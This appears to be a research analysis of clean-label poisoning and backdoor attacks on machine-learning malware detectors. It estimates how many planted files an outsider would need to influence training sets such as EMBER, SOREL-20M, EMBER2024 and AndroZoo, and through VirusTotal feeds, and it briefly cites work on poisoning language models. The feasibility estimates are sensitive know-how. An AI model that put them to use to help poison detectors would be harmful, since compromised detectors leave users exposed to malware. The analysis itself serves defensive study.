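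Raw-byte detectors show a similar contrast. When Xin and colleagues increased the poisoned share of MalConv's update from 1% to 10% (320 to 3,200 files), a plain trigger's success rose from 5% to 31%. With files altered to look more like malware, success was 73% at both rates in one variant and rose from 65% to 77% in the other. The team poisoned the most malware-like files first, so the smaller attack already included the best ones. Results often varied by 10 to 20 points between runs, so the extra files could still have provided a modest benefit.

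### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments separates the two hypotheses. When the training set stays at 600,000 files, going from 3,000 poisoned files to 6,000 doubles both the count and the rate, so the results can't show which one matters. No malware study appears to have held the number of poisoned files fixed while enlarging the training set, or to have poisoned a set on the scale of SOREL-20M. Xin and colleagues took their malware from SOREL-20M but trained on only 32,000 files. In Severi and colleagues' test with a fifth of the data, the attacker could see only that fifth, but the victim still trained on the full set.

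Two teams attacked LightGBM at the same 1% rate, with 17 editable features and the same two ways of choosing trigger values, so their results can be roughly compared. Severi and colleagues poisoned 6,000 of 600,000 files, and the detector caught 59% and 56% of malware carrying the trigger. Utomo and colleagues poisoned about 1,200 of 120,000 files at random, and their detector caught 22% and 30%. The attack with a fifth as many poisoned files was stronger, which would not be expected if only the count mattered.

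That result only slightly favours the rate, because the teams used different versions of EMBER. Changing the data can have a larger effect than the one in question, as Utomo and colleagues showed when they got much weaker results with random goodware on EMBER2024.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports a test that is missing for malware detectors. It kept the number of poisoned examples fixed while varying the size of the training set, using neural networks that learn which examples belong together. With 300 poisoned examples, the attack worked equally well on training sets of 50,000 to three million examples, even though the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it worked well up to about a million examples, but dilution weakened it at two and three million.

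*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to poison language models across a more than twentyfold range of training data. This result does not necessarily apply to malware detectors, because language models usually grow with their training data and larger ones learn from fewer examples, while a detector may stay the same size as its training set grows.

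Whether the requirement grows with the training set matters much more for some detectors than for others. With 60 million training files, Severi and colleagues' attack on LightGBM might need 6,000 to 600,000 poisoned files, and Tian and colleagues' attack on a neural network might need 30 to 3,000. Even if the requirement grows in proportion to the training set, the network attack needs fewer files than the lowest estimate for LightGBM. Both ranges assume that the attacks would otherwise work as well on the vendor's data as on EMBER.

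Vendors can also make the requirement grow with the training set by setting a defence's limits as percentages of the set. The version of Tian and colleagues' defence that worked best on EMBER merged any range of feature values holding less than 8% of the files with a neighbouring range. As the training set grows, a fixed number of poisoned files with a rare value makes up a smaller share of it, so those files are less likely to keep their own range.

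A minimum leaf size of 0.1% would work in a similar way, requiring 60,000 files per leaf in a set of 60 million. But it would make small groups of real malware harder to learn. Of the 6,787 malware families that Joyce and colleagues identified in EMBER2024, 3,124 have five files or fewer.

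## What are EMBER and SOREL-20M made of, and how many files is one percent?

One percent is 6,000 files in EMBER's labelled training set, 26,260 in EMBER2024 and about 127,000 in SOREL-20M. Whether an outsider could have supplied that many depends on where each collection's files came from and how its builders chose them.

### EMBER 2017 and 2018

Anderson and Roth built EMBER at Endgame, a security company that later became part of Elastic. According to Endgame's *Introducing Ember*, VirusTotal scanned all 1.1 million programs in the first edition during 2017. The training set has 300,000 malware files, 300,000 benign files and 300,000 unlabeled files. The 200,000 files in the test set, half of them malware, first appeared in November and December 2017.

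The unlabelled files are for research on methods that can learn without labels, and an ordinary detector doesn't train on them. Some later publications still include them in EMBER's training size, giving it as 900,000 files. One percent of that would be 9,000 files, 50% more than the 6,000 that Severi and colleagues used for their 1% attack.

Anderson and Roth counted a file as goodware only if none of VirusTotal's scanners detected it when they collected the data, and as malware only if more than 40 did. They call the dataset relatively easy because the labelled part leaves out files on which scanners disagree. The rule also makes it harder for an attacker to plant harmless files, because a single false alarm would keep a file out of the goodware.

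The 2018 edition has one million files. *EMBERSim* (Corlătescu, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes 600,000 labelled training files, 200,000 labelled test files and 200,000 unlabelled files, with the labelled parts again split evenly. One percent of the labelled training set is therefore 6,000 files in both editions.

Roth chose the 2018 files differently, however. In an abstract for CAMLIS (2019), a conference on machine learning for security, he explains that he wanted a test set that was harder to classify. He also removed the worst outliers and reduced the number of files with duplicate features. Elastic warns researchers who combine the two years of data about this difference.

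Removing outliers might also remove some poisoned files, especially those with very rare feature values. Utomo and colleagues altered files that were already in a 2018 edition, so their poisoned files never went through that step.

Anyone can submit files to VirusTotal, so an outsider could in principle have supplied almost any of EMBER's goodware. The main exception is older software. About 5% of the files in the 2018 edition, most of them goodware, first appeared before that year, so someone who began submitting in 2018 could not have supplied them.

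Anderson and Roth don't report who submitted the files, how many other files met their labelling rules, or how they chose among them, so we can't calculate how many files an outsider would have had to submit to get 6,000 into the training set. Those 6,000 files in the training set would average about 20 a day from January to October 2017.

Some of EMBER's labels may also be out of date. Corlătescu and colleagues looked up the 2018 files on VirusTotal again and used a tool that converts scanners' names for malware into standard tags. Of the 400,000 goodware files in the training and test sets, 21,208 (5.3%) now had such tags. The team attributes this to adware and similar programs that vendors classify differently, so a tag doesn't prove that the original label was wrong. But 5.3% is more than twice the share of goodware that Severi and colleagues poisoned in their 1% attack. Disagreement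 between scanners thus affects more of EMBER's goodware than many published attacks would.

### SOREL-20M

Sophos, an antivirus vendor, and ReversingLabs, a threat-intelligence company, released SOREL-20M in December 2020. Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020) gives the exact total as 19,724,997 Windows programs. ReversingLabs first saw them between January 2017 and April 2019, and Harang and Rudd (2020), in *SOREL-20M*, recommend dividing them by that date:

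| Part | First seen | Malware | Goodware | Goodware share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 January 2017 to 29 November 2018 | 7,596,407 | 5,102,606 | 40% |
| Validation | 29 November 2018 to 12 January 2019 | 962,222 | 1,533,579 | 61% |
| Test | 12 January to 10 April 2019 | 1,360,622 | 2,834,441 | 68% |

The three parts add up to about 335,000 fewer files than the published total. Feature extraction failed on some files, which may explain the gap.

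SOREL-20M as a whole has roughly equal numbers of malware and goodware files, but only 5,102,606 of the 12,699,013 files in its training set are goodware. One percent of the training set is 126,990 files. That is about 182 files for each of the 697 days in the training period, and it equals 2.5% of the goodware files in the training set.

The collection averages about 7,300 goodware files a day in the training period but about 32,000 a day in the test period. Harang and Rudd don't explain whether ReversingLabs was receiving more goodware by then or the builders were keeping more of it. If a vendor trained only on files from the test period, which is the last 88 days, 1% would be about 42,000 files, or 477 a day, but only 1.5% of the goodware. An outsider would need fewer files in total but would have to place them more than twice as fast.

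SOREL-20M's labelling rule is less clear than EMBER's. Sophos AI combined its own sources with external ones to give each file a single label, but did not publish the rule. Sophos AI's entry for the dataset in Amazon's public data registry, *Sophos/ReversingLabs 20 Million malware detection dataset*, mentions only in-house labelling methods. The dataset includes the number of ReversingLabs detections for each file, but that number alone did not determine the label. It is therefore unclear whether one false alarm would have kept a harmless file out of the goodware.

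The sources of the files are also unclear. The documentation mentions a ReversingLabs feed and the company's telemetry, but it doesn't break the files down into public submissions, customers' files and exchanges with other companies. An outsider's files could have been included only if they reached ReversingLabs. The published figures don't show whether outsiders supplied a small or very large share of the goodware.

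Sophos released the malware files in a disabled form but withheld the goodware because of possible intellectual property claims. Outside researchers have the features extracted from the goodware, but they can't open the five million goodware programs in the training set to look for signs of a common author.

### EMBER2024

Joyce, of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, and colleagues built EMBER2024 with Anderson and Roth. Joyce and colleagues used files that people first submitted to VirusTotal between 24 September 2023 and 14 December 2024. The first 52 weeks form the training set of 2,626,000 files, half malware and half goodware. It covers six file types:

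| File type | Training files | 1% | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Windows | 1,560,000 | 15,600 | 300 |
| 64-bit Windows | 520,000 | 5,200 | 100 |
| .NET (Windows programs built on a Microsoft framework) | 260,000 | 2,600 | 50 |
| Android apps | 208,000 | 2,080 | 40 |
| PDF documents | 52,000 | 520 | 10 |
| Linux programs | 26,000 | 260 | 5 |
| All types | 2,626,000 | 26,260 | 505 |

Each week has 25,250 places for goodware, so 505 poisoned files would take up 2% of them.

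The total is misleading if the attacker cares about only one file type. Joyce and colleagues trained some detectors on all the files and others on a single type. An outsider would need 100 files a week to poison 1% of the training set for the 64-bit Windows detector, and five a week for the Linux detector. If the outsider used only 64-bit Windows programs to poison 1% of the whole collection, those 505 files would make up about a tenth of the 5,000 goodware files included for that type each week.

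EMBER2024 may be the most open of these collections to an outsider. It includes only files that were new to VirusTotal, which rules out copies of well-known programs but not newly written ones. In principle, an outsider's new file could therefore have filled any goodware place if it passed the labelling and near-duplicate checks.

Joyce and colleagues also disclose more than the builders of the other collections, having published their labelling rules, weekly quotas and selection code. But the paper doesn't report how many eligible files they could choose from each week or how many different people submitted them.

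If there were ten genuine eligible files for every goodware place, or 252,500 a week, an outsider would need about 5,150 eligible files a week to fill 505 places by random selection. If there were only just enough genuine files to fill the places, the outsider would need about 515.

### The same rate in different training sets

The share of goodware differs widely between two vendors' private datasets. *ALOHA* (Rudd, Ducau and colleagues, 2019) describes a Sophos detector trained on 8,775,185 Windows programs collected from a threat-intelligence feed between September 2017 and September 2018, of which 18% were goodware. FireEye (2019), another security company, describes a production-scale training set of 12.5 million files, 2.2 million of them malware, which leaves about 82% goodware.

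Some of this difference comes from the builders' choices. For example, FireEye reduced the number of files from common malware families. Rudd and colleagues counted a file with one detection as goodware, while EMBER 2017 and EMBER2024 required zero detections. Even the two Sophos collections differ. The 2019 set has less than half SOREL-20M's share of goodware, even though it falls entirely within SOREL-20M's training period.

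The next table converts three poisoning rates into numbers of files. Two of the rates, 1% of the whole set and 2% of the goodware, come from Severi and colleagues' attack with 6,000 files. The rate in the last column comes from the 30 files that Tian and colleagues used against a neural network. All counts assume that poisoned files replace existing ones.

| Training set | All files | Goodware | 1% of all files | Class rate at 1% of all files | 2% of goodware | 0.01% of goodware |
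|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER 2017 or 2018, labelled | 600,000 | 300,000 | 6,000 | 2% | 6,000 | 30 |
| EMBER2024 | 2,626,000 | 1,313,000 | 26,260 | 2% | 26,260 | 131 |
| SOREL-20M | 12,699,013 | 5,102,606 | 126,990 | 2.5% | 102,052 | 510 |
| Sophos, 2019 | 8,775,185 | 1,587,035 | 87,752 | 5.5% | 31,741 | 159 |
| FireEye, 2019 | 12.5 million | About 10.3 million | 125,000 | 1.2% | About 206,000 | About 1,030 |

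Severi and colleagues' result can be read as 1% of all files or 2% of the goodware. Both readings give the same number of files in EMBER, but they can differ greatly in unbalanced sets. The same attack would need about 88,000 files in the Sophos set on the first reading and 32,000 on the second. In FireEye's set, it would need 125,000 on the first and 206,000 on the second. The percentage of goodware is probably the better guide for clean-label attacks, but none of the attacks described so far varied the class balance while keeping everything else the same.

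The network attack seems to need few files in every collection. If the number it needs grows in proportion to the goodware, it would take two or three files a week in EMBER2024 and fewer than one a day in SOREL-20M. If the number stays fixed, 30 files would be enough in either.

The range is wider for LightGBM. To repeat Severi and colleagues' 1% test on SOREL-20M, an attacker would need 182 files a day if those files must still make up 1% of the whole training set. If 6,000 files are enough regardless of the training set's size, the attacker would need nine a day, and the files would make up only 0.05% of the set.

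Less informed attackers need far more files. Severi and colleagues' most limited attacker poisoned 4% of the training data and still hid only a minority of the marked malware. That rate is about 105,000 files in EMBER2024 and 508,000 in SOREL-20M, or a tenth of SOREL-20M's goodware. Shapira and colleagues used 8.7% to hide one chosen file, which is about 228,000 files in EMBER2024 and 1.1 million in SOREL-20M.

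### How a benchmark differs from a vendor's data

These collections are finished, so nobody can now plant a file in them by submitting it to VirusTotal or ReversingLabs. Elastic made the original EMBER repository read-only in April 2026. Researchers simulate an attack by altering some of the collected files or inserting others, then training a new detector. This measures how poisoned files affect a detector once they are in the training set, but not whether a vendor would have collected them.

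A vendor's training set keeps changing. Endgame warned that its EMBER model, unlike a commercial one, would not be constantly updated with new data. At CAMLIS, Konstantin Berlin of Sophos explained that labels can also change after collection, and that a vendor may have to adjust its labelling method across an entire dataset. A planted file labelled as goodware in one version may therefore be missing from the next or have a different label.

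The outsider's share also depends on how long the vendor keeps old files. Suppose an outsider fills 2% of the goodware places every week for a year. If the vendor trains on that year alone, the outsider's share of the goodware is 2%. If it trains on five years of equal size, the share falls to 0.4%, and the outsider would have to keep going for all five years to reach 2%.

Because the benchmarks are public, researchers can give a simulated attacker the exact training data. A real outsider would not have a vendor's private training set, which may also include files the outsider cannot supply. Severi and colleagues note that vendors can combine outside feeds with small sets of their own vetted programs. How much this reduces the outsider's share depends on the number of vetted files and the weight the vendor gives them in training.

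Even SOREL-20M is probably small by commercial standards, since Harang and Rudd, like Severi and colleagues, put commercial training sets at tens to hundreds of millions of files. Sophos AI found that 20 million files were enough to rank competing models reliably, which is a different purpose from training the best possible detector. In a set of 100 million files, half of them goodware, 1% would be a million files and 0.01% of the goodware would be 5,000 files.

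If the number of files an outsider can supply grows with the vendor's collection, these larger counts are no harder to reach. The Next Wave (2024), a US government technology journal, reports that the central systems of large antivirus vendors receive millions of files a day. At two million a day, a vendor would take about six days to receive as many files as SOREL-20M's training set contains.

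## What is AndroZoo made of, and what share could one app publisher hold?

AndroZoo, the University of Luxembourg's archive of Android apps, is still growing, whereas EMBER and SOREL-20M no longer accept new files. Its catalogue listed 26,301,149 app files on 7 October 2025 (Gori Savellini, Squartini and Riccaboni, 2026, *A large-scale dataset of Android applications and their SDK dependencies*). One percent of that is about 263,000 files, far more than an ordinary publisher produces. But researchers train on samples from the archive, and one publisher's share of a sample can be much larger or smaller than its share of the archive, depending on how they draw the sample.

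### How apps get into the archive

VirusTotal accepts files from anyone, whereas AndroZoo's team collects most of its files itself. The team runs crawlers, programs that browse app stores and download the free apps. *AndroZoo++* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2017) explains that a crawler first checks whether it already has the file from that store. If not, it downloads the file, computes a hash (a fingerprint that changes if any byte changes) and archives the file. An outsider therefore has to publish an app in a store that the crawlers visit, then wait for them to find it.

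The check for earlier downloads covers only one store at a time. If two stores offer the same file, the catalogue lists it once and names both stores, but if the copies differ at all, they count as separate files. Such differences are common. *Beyond Google Play* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared 17 stores and found 546,703 apps with copies that had the same name, version and developer but different hashes. One version of the app Kugou had 14 hashes, and its copies differed only in a small file that identifies the store. One version of a publisher's app can therefore appear in the archive as several files.

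The crawlers also miss some apps. Google limits how many apps an account can download in a given period. Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues (2024) point out in *AndroZoo* that nobody can list everything on Google Play, so they can't calculate what fraction the archive holds. Wang and colleagues' work allows a rough estimate. In 2017 they had details of 2,031,946 Google Play apps but had downloaded 287,110 of them. AndroZoo had files for 1,553,382 of the rest, or 89%. Wang and colleagues started their search from an existing list of 1.5 million apps, so the archive's coverage of new apps from unknown publishers may have been lower.

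### Google Play and the other sources

The crawlers had seen 23,348,168 of the files, or 88.8%, on Google Play. They had seen the other 2,952,981 only elsewhere, though some of these may also have been on Google Play. AndroZoo's *Lists of APKs* warns that if the catalogue doesn't list a particular store for a file, this means only that the crawlers didn't see the file there.

*Eight Years of Rider Measurement in the Android Malware Ecosystem* (2018) reports that in April 2017, when AndroZoo held about 5.7 million files, 73% came from Google Play and 13% from Anzhi, a Chinese store, leaving 14% for all other sources. *Datasets of Android Applications* (Geiger and Malavolta, 2018) names AppChina as the third major source and also lists smaller stores, files from torrents and a research collection of known malware. *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024)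 adds VirusShare and VirusTotal, so AndroZoo is not purely a crawl of app stores.

Google Play has become even more dominant since then, and the 2017 and 2025 figures suggest that it supplied about 93% of the files added in between. Anzhi has closed, which Alecci and colleagues give as one possible reason the archive grew more slowly in 2023. The crawlers added two to four million files in most earlier years, but about 2.4 million from December 2023 to October 2025, or 1.3 million a year. AndroZoo's website has since shown a total of 27,429,858 files.

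### Training sets drawn from AndroZoo

Researchers usually select apps by date and by the number of VirusTotal scanners that flag them as malware. The table compares four collections drawn from AndroZoo with the older Drebin set. Two of the four, *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) and *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), cover 2013 to 2025 except 2015, for which the archive has too few usable entries. Both were built to study how detectors lose accuracy as apps change.

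| Collection | Apps | Period | Detections needed for malware | Goodware share | 1% of all apps | Same number as a share of goodware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 275,000 | 2017–2020 | 10 or more | 55% | 2,750 | 1.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | 149,534 | January 2015–October 2016 | 4 or more | 90% | 1,495 | 1.1% |
| LAMDA | 1,008,381 | 2013–2025 | 4 or more | 63% | 10,084 | 1.6% |
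| McNdroid | 858,859 | 2013–2025 | 4 or more | – | 8,589 | – |
| Drebin | 129,013 | 2010–2012 | – | 96% | 1,290 | 1.0% |

An attacker needs fewer files than these if the researchers hold back part of the collection for testing. Yang and colleagues trained on 67% of their apps, so 1% of their training set is about 1,000 apps. Their attack used a tenth of that by default. Tian and colleagues trained on 220,000 apps, so 1% is 2,200.

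Drebin's apps are older than AndroZoo, which began collecting in 2013, so a publisher working today could not have supplied any of them. Drebin is also much smaller than the recent collections, so an attack that requires 1% of all apps would need nearly eight times as many files in LAMDA as in Drebin.

Even a filter that removes many files reduces an outsider's share of a collection only if it removes a larger fraction of the outsider's files than of genuine ones. For McNdroid, Kamol and colleagues started with about 1.5 million apps and kept the 57% for which they could extract code features, a map of the program's internal calls, and a record of its behaviour in a sandbox. If an outsider's apps are ordinary working programs, they may pass at the same rate as everyone else's, which would leave the outsider's share unchanged.

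### How the draw changes a publisher's share

If apps are drawn at random, a publisher's expected share of the sample is the same as its share of the pool. The next table shows what 1% amounts to for several pools a researcher might use.

| Pool | Files | 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Whole catalogue, October 2025 | 26,301,149 | 263,011 |
| Files seen on Google Play | 23,348,168 | 233,482 |
| Files not seen on Google Play | 2,952,981 | 29,530 |
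| Files added from 2017 to 2020 | About 8.8 million | About 88,000 |
| One file per app, December 2023 | 8,708,304 | 87,083 |
| One year of additions at the recent pace | About 1.3 million | About 13,000 |

These pools include malware and files that a few scanners flagged, so 1% of the eligible goodware would be somewhat fewer apps than 1% of a pool. LAMDA and McNdroid count an app as goodware only if no scanner flags it. In 2017, at least one scanner flagged about 14% of the archive's Google Play apps.

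Selecting apps from a recent period shrinks the pool, so a publisher who was active then can supply a larger share of it. Spreading a collection over many years has the opposite effect. Haque and colleagues aimed for 50,000 goodware and 50,000 malware apps from each year, and their 2025 portion has 44,640 goodware apps. A publisher who started in 2025 would have to supply 23% of those goodware apps to make up 1% of the whole collection.

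This protection depends on reliable dates. The date stored inside an app file is sometimes invalid or manipulated, according to AndroZoo. Since June 2020, AndroZoo's crawlers have also recorded the upload date that Google provides, which Alecci and colleagues consider reliable.

Excluding Google Play cuts the pool by almost nine-tenths. Taking equal numbers from several stores can favour a publisher even more. For example, a researcher might take 10,000 goodware apps from each of five stores, one of which has only 50,000 eligible files. A publisher with 2,500 of those files would get about 500 into the collection, or 1% of the collection's goodware. If the researcher instead drew 50,000 files at random from the whole catalogue, the publisher could expect about five.

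Some of AndroZoo's sources are small. F-Droid, a repository of open-source apps, had only 2,697 apps in March 2018, according to Geiger and Malavolta. *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* used several sources so that no single one would dominate. This makes a dataset more varied, but a researcher who does it should also check how many publishers supply each source.

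Carelessly mixing apps from different stores can also mislead a detector without any attacker. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reports an experiment with 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. The detector partly learned to tell the stores apart, and play.google.com became one of the five features that most strongly indicated goodware. A clean-label backdoor exploits the same reliance on features that correlate with the labels but don't show whether an app is malicious.

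A publisher with 1% of the eligible goodware can expect to supply 0.5% of a training set that is half malware, and 0.9% of one that is 90% goodware, as in some earlier Android studies. Its expected share of the goodware is 1% in both cases, so the malware ratio probably matters less to a clean-label attack than these figures suggest.

The detection threshold for malware has a similar effect. Raising LAMDA's threshold from four scanners to ten would remove 58% of its malware and none of its goodware, according to Haque and colleagues. Goodware would then make up 80% of the set instead of 63%. The share of the whole set held by a publisher with 1% of the goodware would rise from 0.63% to 0.80% without the publisher adding a file.

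AndroZoo keeps successive versions of an app as separate files, with an average of 2.74 per app in December 2023. The most for one app was 1,986, for a test version of Google Chrome. That app has 1,986 chances to appear in a sample drawn from all files. Keeping only one file per app before sampling leaves it with one chance and reduces its expected share of the sample by a factor of more than 700.

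Removing exact duplicates, as Kamol and colleagues did, has no such effect because each version has its own hash. Researchers can even increase the influence of a frequently updated app by selecting apps and then keeping every version of each. Gori Savellini and colleagues did this for a study of the outside code that apps contain, collecting 334,719 files from 99,722 apps. An app with 1,986 versions would make up about 0.6% of a collection that size if it were selected.

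### How much publishers actually hold

Android developers sign their apps with a cryptographic key, and researchers often use the matching certificate to identify the developer. Wang and colleagues found 538,283 developers on Google Play in 2017, with an average of between three and four apps each. At AndroZoo's average number of versions per app, that is about ten files per developer, or 0.00004% of the archive's Google Play files.

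The average is a poor guide to the largest publishers. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) gives counts for families of malicious and unwanted apps on users' devices. One malware family, Necro, had 985 files with 288 app names and 608 certificates. Another, Hiddad, had about 128,000 files, 11,000 names and 9,000 certificates. If one publisher had placed 128,000 harmless files in AndroZoo, they would make up about 0.5% of the catalogue.

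A family may include files from more than one publisher. The study's largest family by number of files, Jiagu, has 248,000 files and 49,000 certificates, and appears to be named after a tool that protects app code. Wang and colleagues report that one Chinese store, 360 Market, required every developer to use a tool of that name, so most of those files may come from unrelated developers. The Hiddad figure is therefore better read as an upper limit for one operation than as an estimate.

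Certificates are also an unreliable way to limit each publisher's share. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* describes publishers who spread their apps over many Google Play accounts so that if Google removes some, the rest stay available. The study also found unwanted apps signed with keys from Android's public source code, which anyone can use. A limit per certificate could therefore fail to restrict a publisher with hundreds of certificates, and could treat unrelated publishers who share a key as one.

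A publisher may need far less than 1%, since Tian and colleagues' Android attack worked with 100 poisoned apps among 120,000 goodware apps. If a researcher drew those 120,000 at random from the 8.8 million files added between 2017 and 2020, a publisher would need about 7,300 files in the pool to expect 100 in the training set. Tian and colleagues consider as few as ten sufficient on Android, and a publisher would need about 730 files in the pool to expect that many.

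Several apps in AndroZoo have more than 730 versions, so one app could reach the smaller figure if the researcher includes every version. But ten near-identical versions of one app might not have the same effect as the atypical apps that Tian and colleagues chose. If the researcher includes only one file per app, the publisher would need hundreds of separate apps.

### Fees, review and removal

Account fees would hardly deter a publisher. *A Longitudinal Study of Google Play* (2018) reports a one-time $25 fee and no limit on the number of apps per developer, so 100 accounts would cost $2,500. Google may have tightened its rules since then. Producing hundreds or thousands of working apps would probably cost much more than the accounts.

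Google also reviews the apps developers submit. Its Play Protect service uses machine learning to estimate how likely each new app is to be abusive, according to *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024). Wang and colleagues found that the whole review took hours in 2017, compared with one to five days in most of the Chinese stores they studied. Such checks are a weak defence against a clean-label attack because the planted apps do nothing harmful. They would help more if reviewers noticed that many apps were nearly the same or came from one publisher.

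The Chinese stores had stricter rules about who could publish. Fourteen of the 16 asked developers for a certificate showing that they owned the software's copyright, and Lenovo's store accepted apps only from registered companies. These requirements would make it more expensive to publish hundreds of apps. However, when Wang and colleagues checked again eight months later, no Chinese store had removed more than 35% of the potentially malicious apps they had found there, while Google Play had removed over 84%.

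Removal may come too late to protect a training set, since the crawlers archive their own copy of each file. A researcher could instead require some sign that people use an app, such as a download. Alecci and colleagues have Google Play data for more than four million apps, and only about 5% of them had never been downloaded, so this rule would exclude few apps. But it would probably stop few attackers, because a publisher could install each app once. Requiring a user rating would be a stronger test, but it would also exclude the 66% of apps that nobody has rated.

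## How many files reach a vendor, and how much of that can one source fill?

AndroZoo publishes its catalogue, so anyone can work out what share of it comes from one publisher. Security vendors rarely disclose what they receive, but many of them get files from VirusTotal, which has the fullest public measurements. In late 2021 VirusTotal received about a million new files a day, and no scanner flagged roughly half of them. One malware family accounted for several percent of the files it received in a year. There appears to be no comparable figure for any publisher of goodware, although clean-label attacks depend on goodware.

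### The VirusTotal feed

VirusTotal sells a feed, a continuous stream of scan reports on everything people submit. For *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022), van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues collected 328 million of these reports, covering 235.7 million files, over the year to 20 December 2021. For the first 11 months, they saved storage by keeping only reports in which at least one scanner had flagged the file. They kept every report from 19 November 2021, so only the last month gives the full volume.

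That month, the feed carried an average of 1,681,470 reports a day on 1,493,410 files, of which 1,028,370 were new to VirusTotal. Reports outnumber files because people resubmit files and ask for re-scans. The busiest day brought 1.5 million new files.

At first scan, 53% of the new files, about 545,000 a day, had no detections. This is probably the best public estimate of how much new goodware reaches VirusTotal, although it includes some malware that every scanner missed. Another 41% had at least four detections.

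Over the whole year, 66% of the files were Windows programs. JavaScript came next with 9%, while Android apps made up 3.4% and Linux programs 0.4%. Because of how the team collected the data, these shares mostly describe flagged files, and the mix among goodware may differ.

If two thirds of the undetected files were also Windows programs, VirusTotal would receive about 360,000 of them a day. An outsider would then have to add about 7,400 files a day to make up 2% of that pool, the share of a class that Severi and colleagues poisoned in their main attack on LightGBM. Reaching the 0.01% that Tian and colleagues needed against a neural network would take 36 a day. Both figures assume that planted files pass the vendor's filters as often as genuine ones and that the vendor draws at random from everything VirusTotal receives.

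Training on a small sample doesn't make the outsider's task easier. At the 2021 volume, VirusTotal received about 3.8 million undetected new files a week, or 150 for each goodware file that EMBER2024 selects weekly. To supply 2% of those selected files, an outsider would need about 78,000 files a week in the pool. The real number would be lower because EMBER2024 takes only six file types and skips near-duplicates, which shrinks the pool of genuine files too.

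### How the volume has changed

VirusTotal employee Martinez reported in *Inside VirusTotal's pants* (2014) that the service received more than 560,000 new files a day. Daily intake had nearly doubled by late 2021, but according to van Liebergen and colleagues, submissions rose until 2019 and then fell, perhaps because some vendors began to share less.

VirusTotal (2025) gives a more recent count for macOS programs alone. On 18 October 2025, it received 9,981 that it had never seen before, and its antivirus engines flagged 67 of them. That leaves 9,914 undetected files, so an outsider would need to supply about 200 a day to account for 2% of them. A vendor that trains a separate macOS detector therefore has far fewer new files to draw on than the headline figure of a million suggests. That day may not be typical, however, and some of the undetected programs may have been malware.

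### What vendors report

Vendors' figures are hard to compare because each company counts something different. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) gives an average of 500,000 malicious files a day from November 2024 to October 2025, 7% more than a year earlier. ReversingLabs, which helped build SOREL-20M, says it processes more than eight million files a day, but this includes files it has processed before.

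*A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (2018), by Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti of Cisco and the French institute Eurecom, describes the files one large security company received from up to 17 outside sources. These included VirusTotal, partner companies, public and private malware trackers, and customers who submitted files. Together they could supply more than a million different files a day, not counting the company's telemetry.

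| Source | Period | Files a day | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal feed | November–December 2021 | 1.03 million | New files of all types |
| Same | Same | 1.49 million | New and previously seen files |
| VirusTotal, macOS only | 18 October 2025 | 9,981 | New programs |
| Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues | Published in 2018 | Over 1 million | Files from outside sources, without telemetry |
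| Kaspersky | November 2024–October 2025 | 500,000 | Malicious files only |
| ReversingLabs | Undated | Over 8 million | Files processed or reprocessed |

Kaspersky's count is close to VirusTotal's for 2021, when 480,000 new files a day had at least one detection and 420,000 had at least four. The vendors' figures don't include goodware, so the number of undetected files on VirusTotal is still the most useful denominator for estimating what share of the goodware a clean-label attacker could supply.

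The volume also changes a lot from week to week. In the last three months of one year, the company that Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues studied received 8.7 million files in its busiest week and 4.7 million in a week in December. A source that supplied 50,000 files every week would have made up 0.6% of the files in the busiest week and 1.1% in the December week. If a vendor retrains on a short recent period, a steady source may therefore make up a larger share of the training data in a quiet month than the annual average suggests.

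### Feeds hold files, telemetry may hold only records

Van Liebergen and colleagues also compared the feed with a large security vendor's telemetry from tens of millions of Windows devices. Over the same month, the telemetry covered 686.5 million files and the feed covered 39.8 million, a ratio of 17 to one. The vendor also had other data, so the telemetry count understates what it could see.

Telemetry would be a strong defence if all of those files could serve as training data. The vendor's product raised alerts on only 1.9 million of them, leaving about 685 million that raised none. An outsider would need about 14 million files in a single month to control 2% of that remainder.

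But the telemetry in this study contained no files. When the product finds a program on a customer's device, it sends the program's hash to a central service to look up its reputation. The vendor stores the hash and some other facts about the file. A hash identifies a program but doesn't contain the imported functions, section properties or byte counts that a detector like EMBER's learns from. To train on the program, the vendor would need a copy of it or would have to compute those features on the device.

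Privacy is one reason for this. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues explain that some customers' settings let the company collect only hashes, because the files may include confidential documents. When the company does obtain the files, it restricts access to them and never shares them with other vendors.

The VirusTotal feed provides the files along with the scanners' verdicts. Subscribers can download any number of the files submitted in the previous seven days. That is convenient for building a training set, but an outsider can submit a file to VirusTotal directly, whereas a file enters telemetry only when it turns up on a customer's device.

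The VirusTotal feed also supplies more malware, while telemetry gives a better picture of the ordinary software on people's computers. In the same month, the feed contained 14.8 million files with at least four detections, nearly eight times as many malicious files as the telemetry. Van Liebergen and colleagues attribute this to people using VirusTotal to share suspicious files but avoiding harmless ones that might contain private data. A vendor that took most of its goodware from VirusTotal would be using the source where ordinary software is scarcer and outsiders can contribute more easily.

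Telemetry can still help a vendor choose training files, because it records how many devices have each program. A vendor could accept goodware only if it appeared on several devices. This would remove many planted files, but also most genuine software. Earlier research cited by van Liebergen and colleagues found that 94% of the files in antivirus telemetry appeared on only one device. Among those files, harmless ones outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to one.

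The two sources shared little malware. Only 1.8% of the feed's files with at least one detection also appeared in the telemetry, as did only 1.2% of those with at least four detections. The vendor had also detected 11.9 million malicious files that were missing from the feed. The team looked up a random million of them on VirusTotal, and 89% had never been submitted there.

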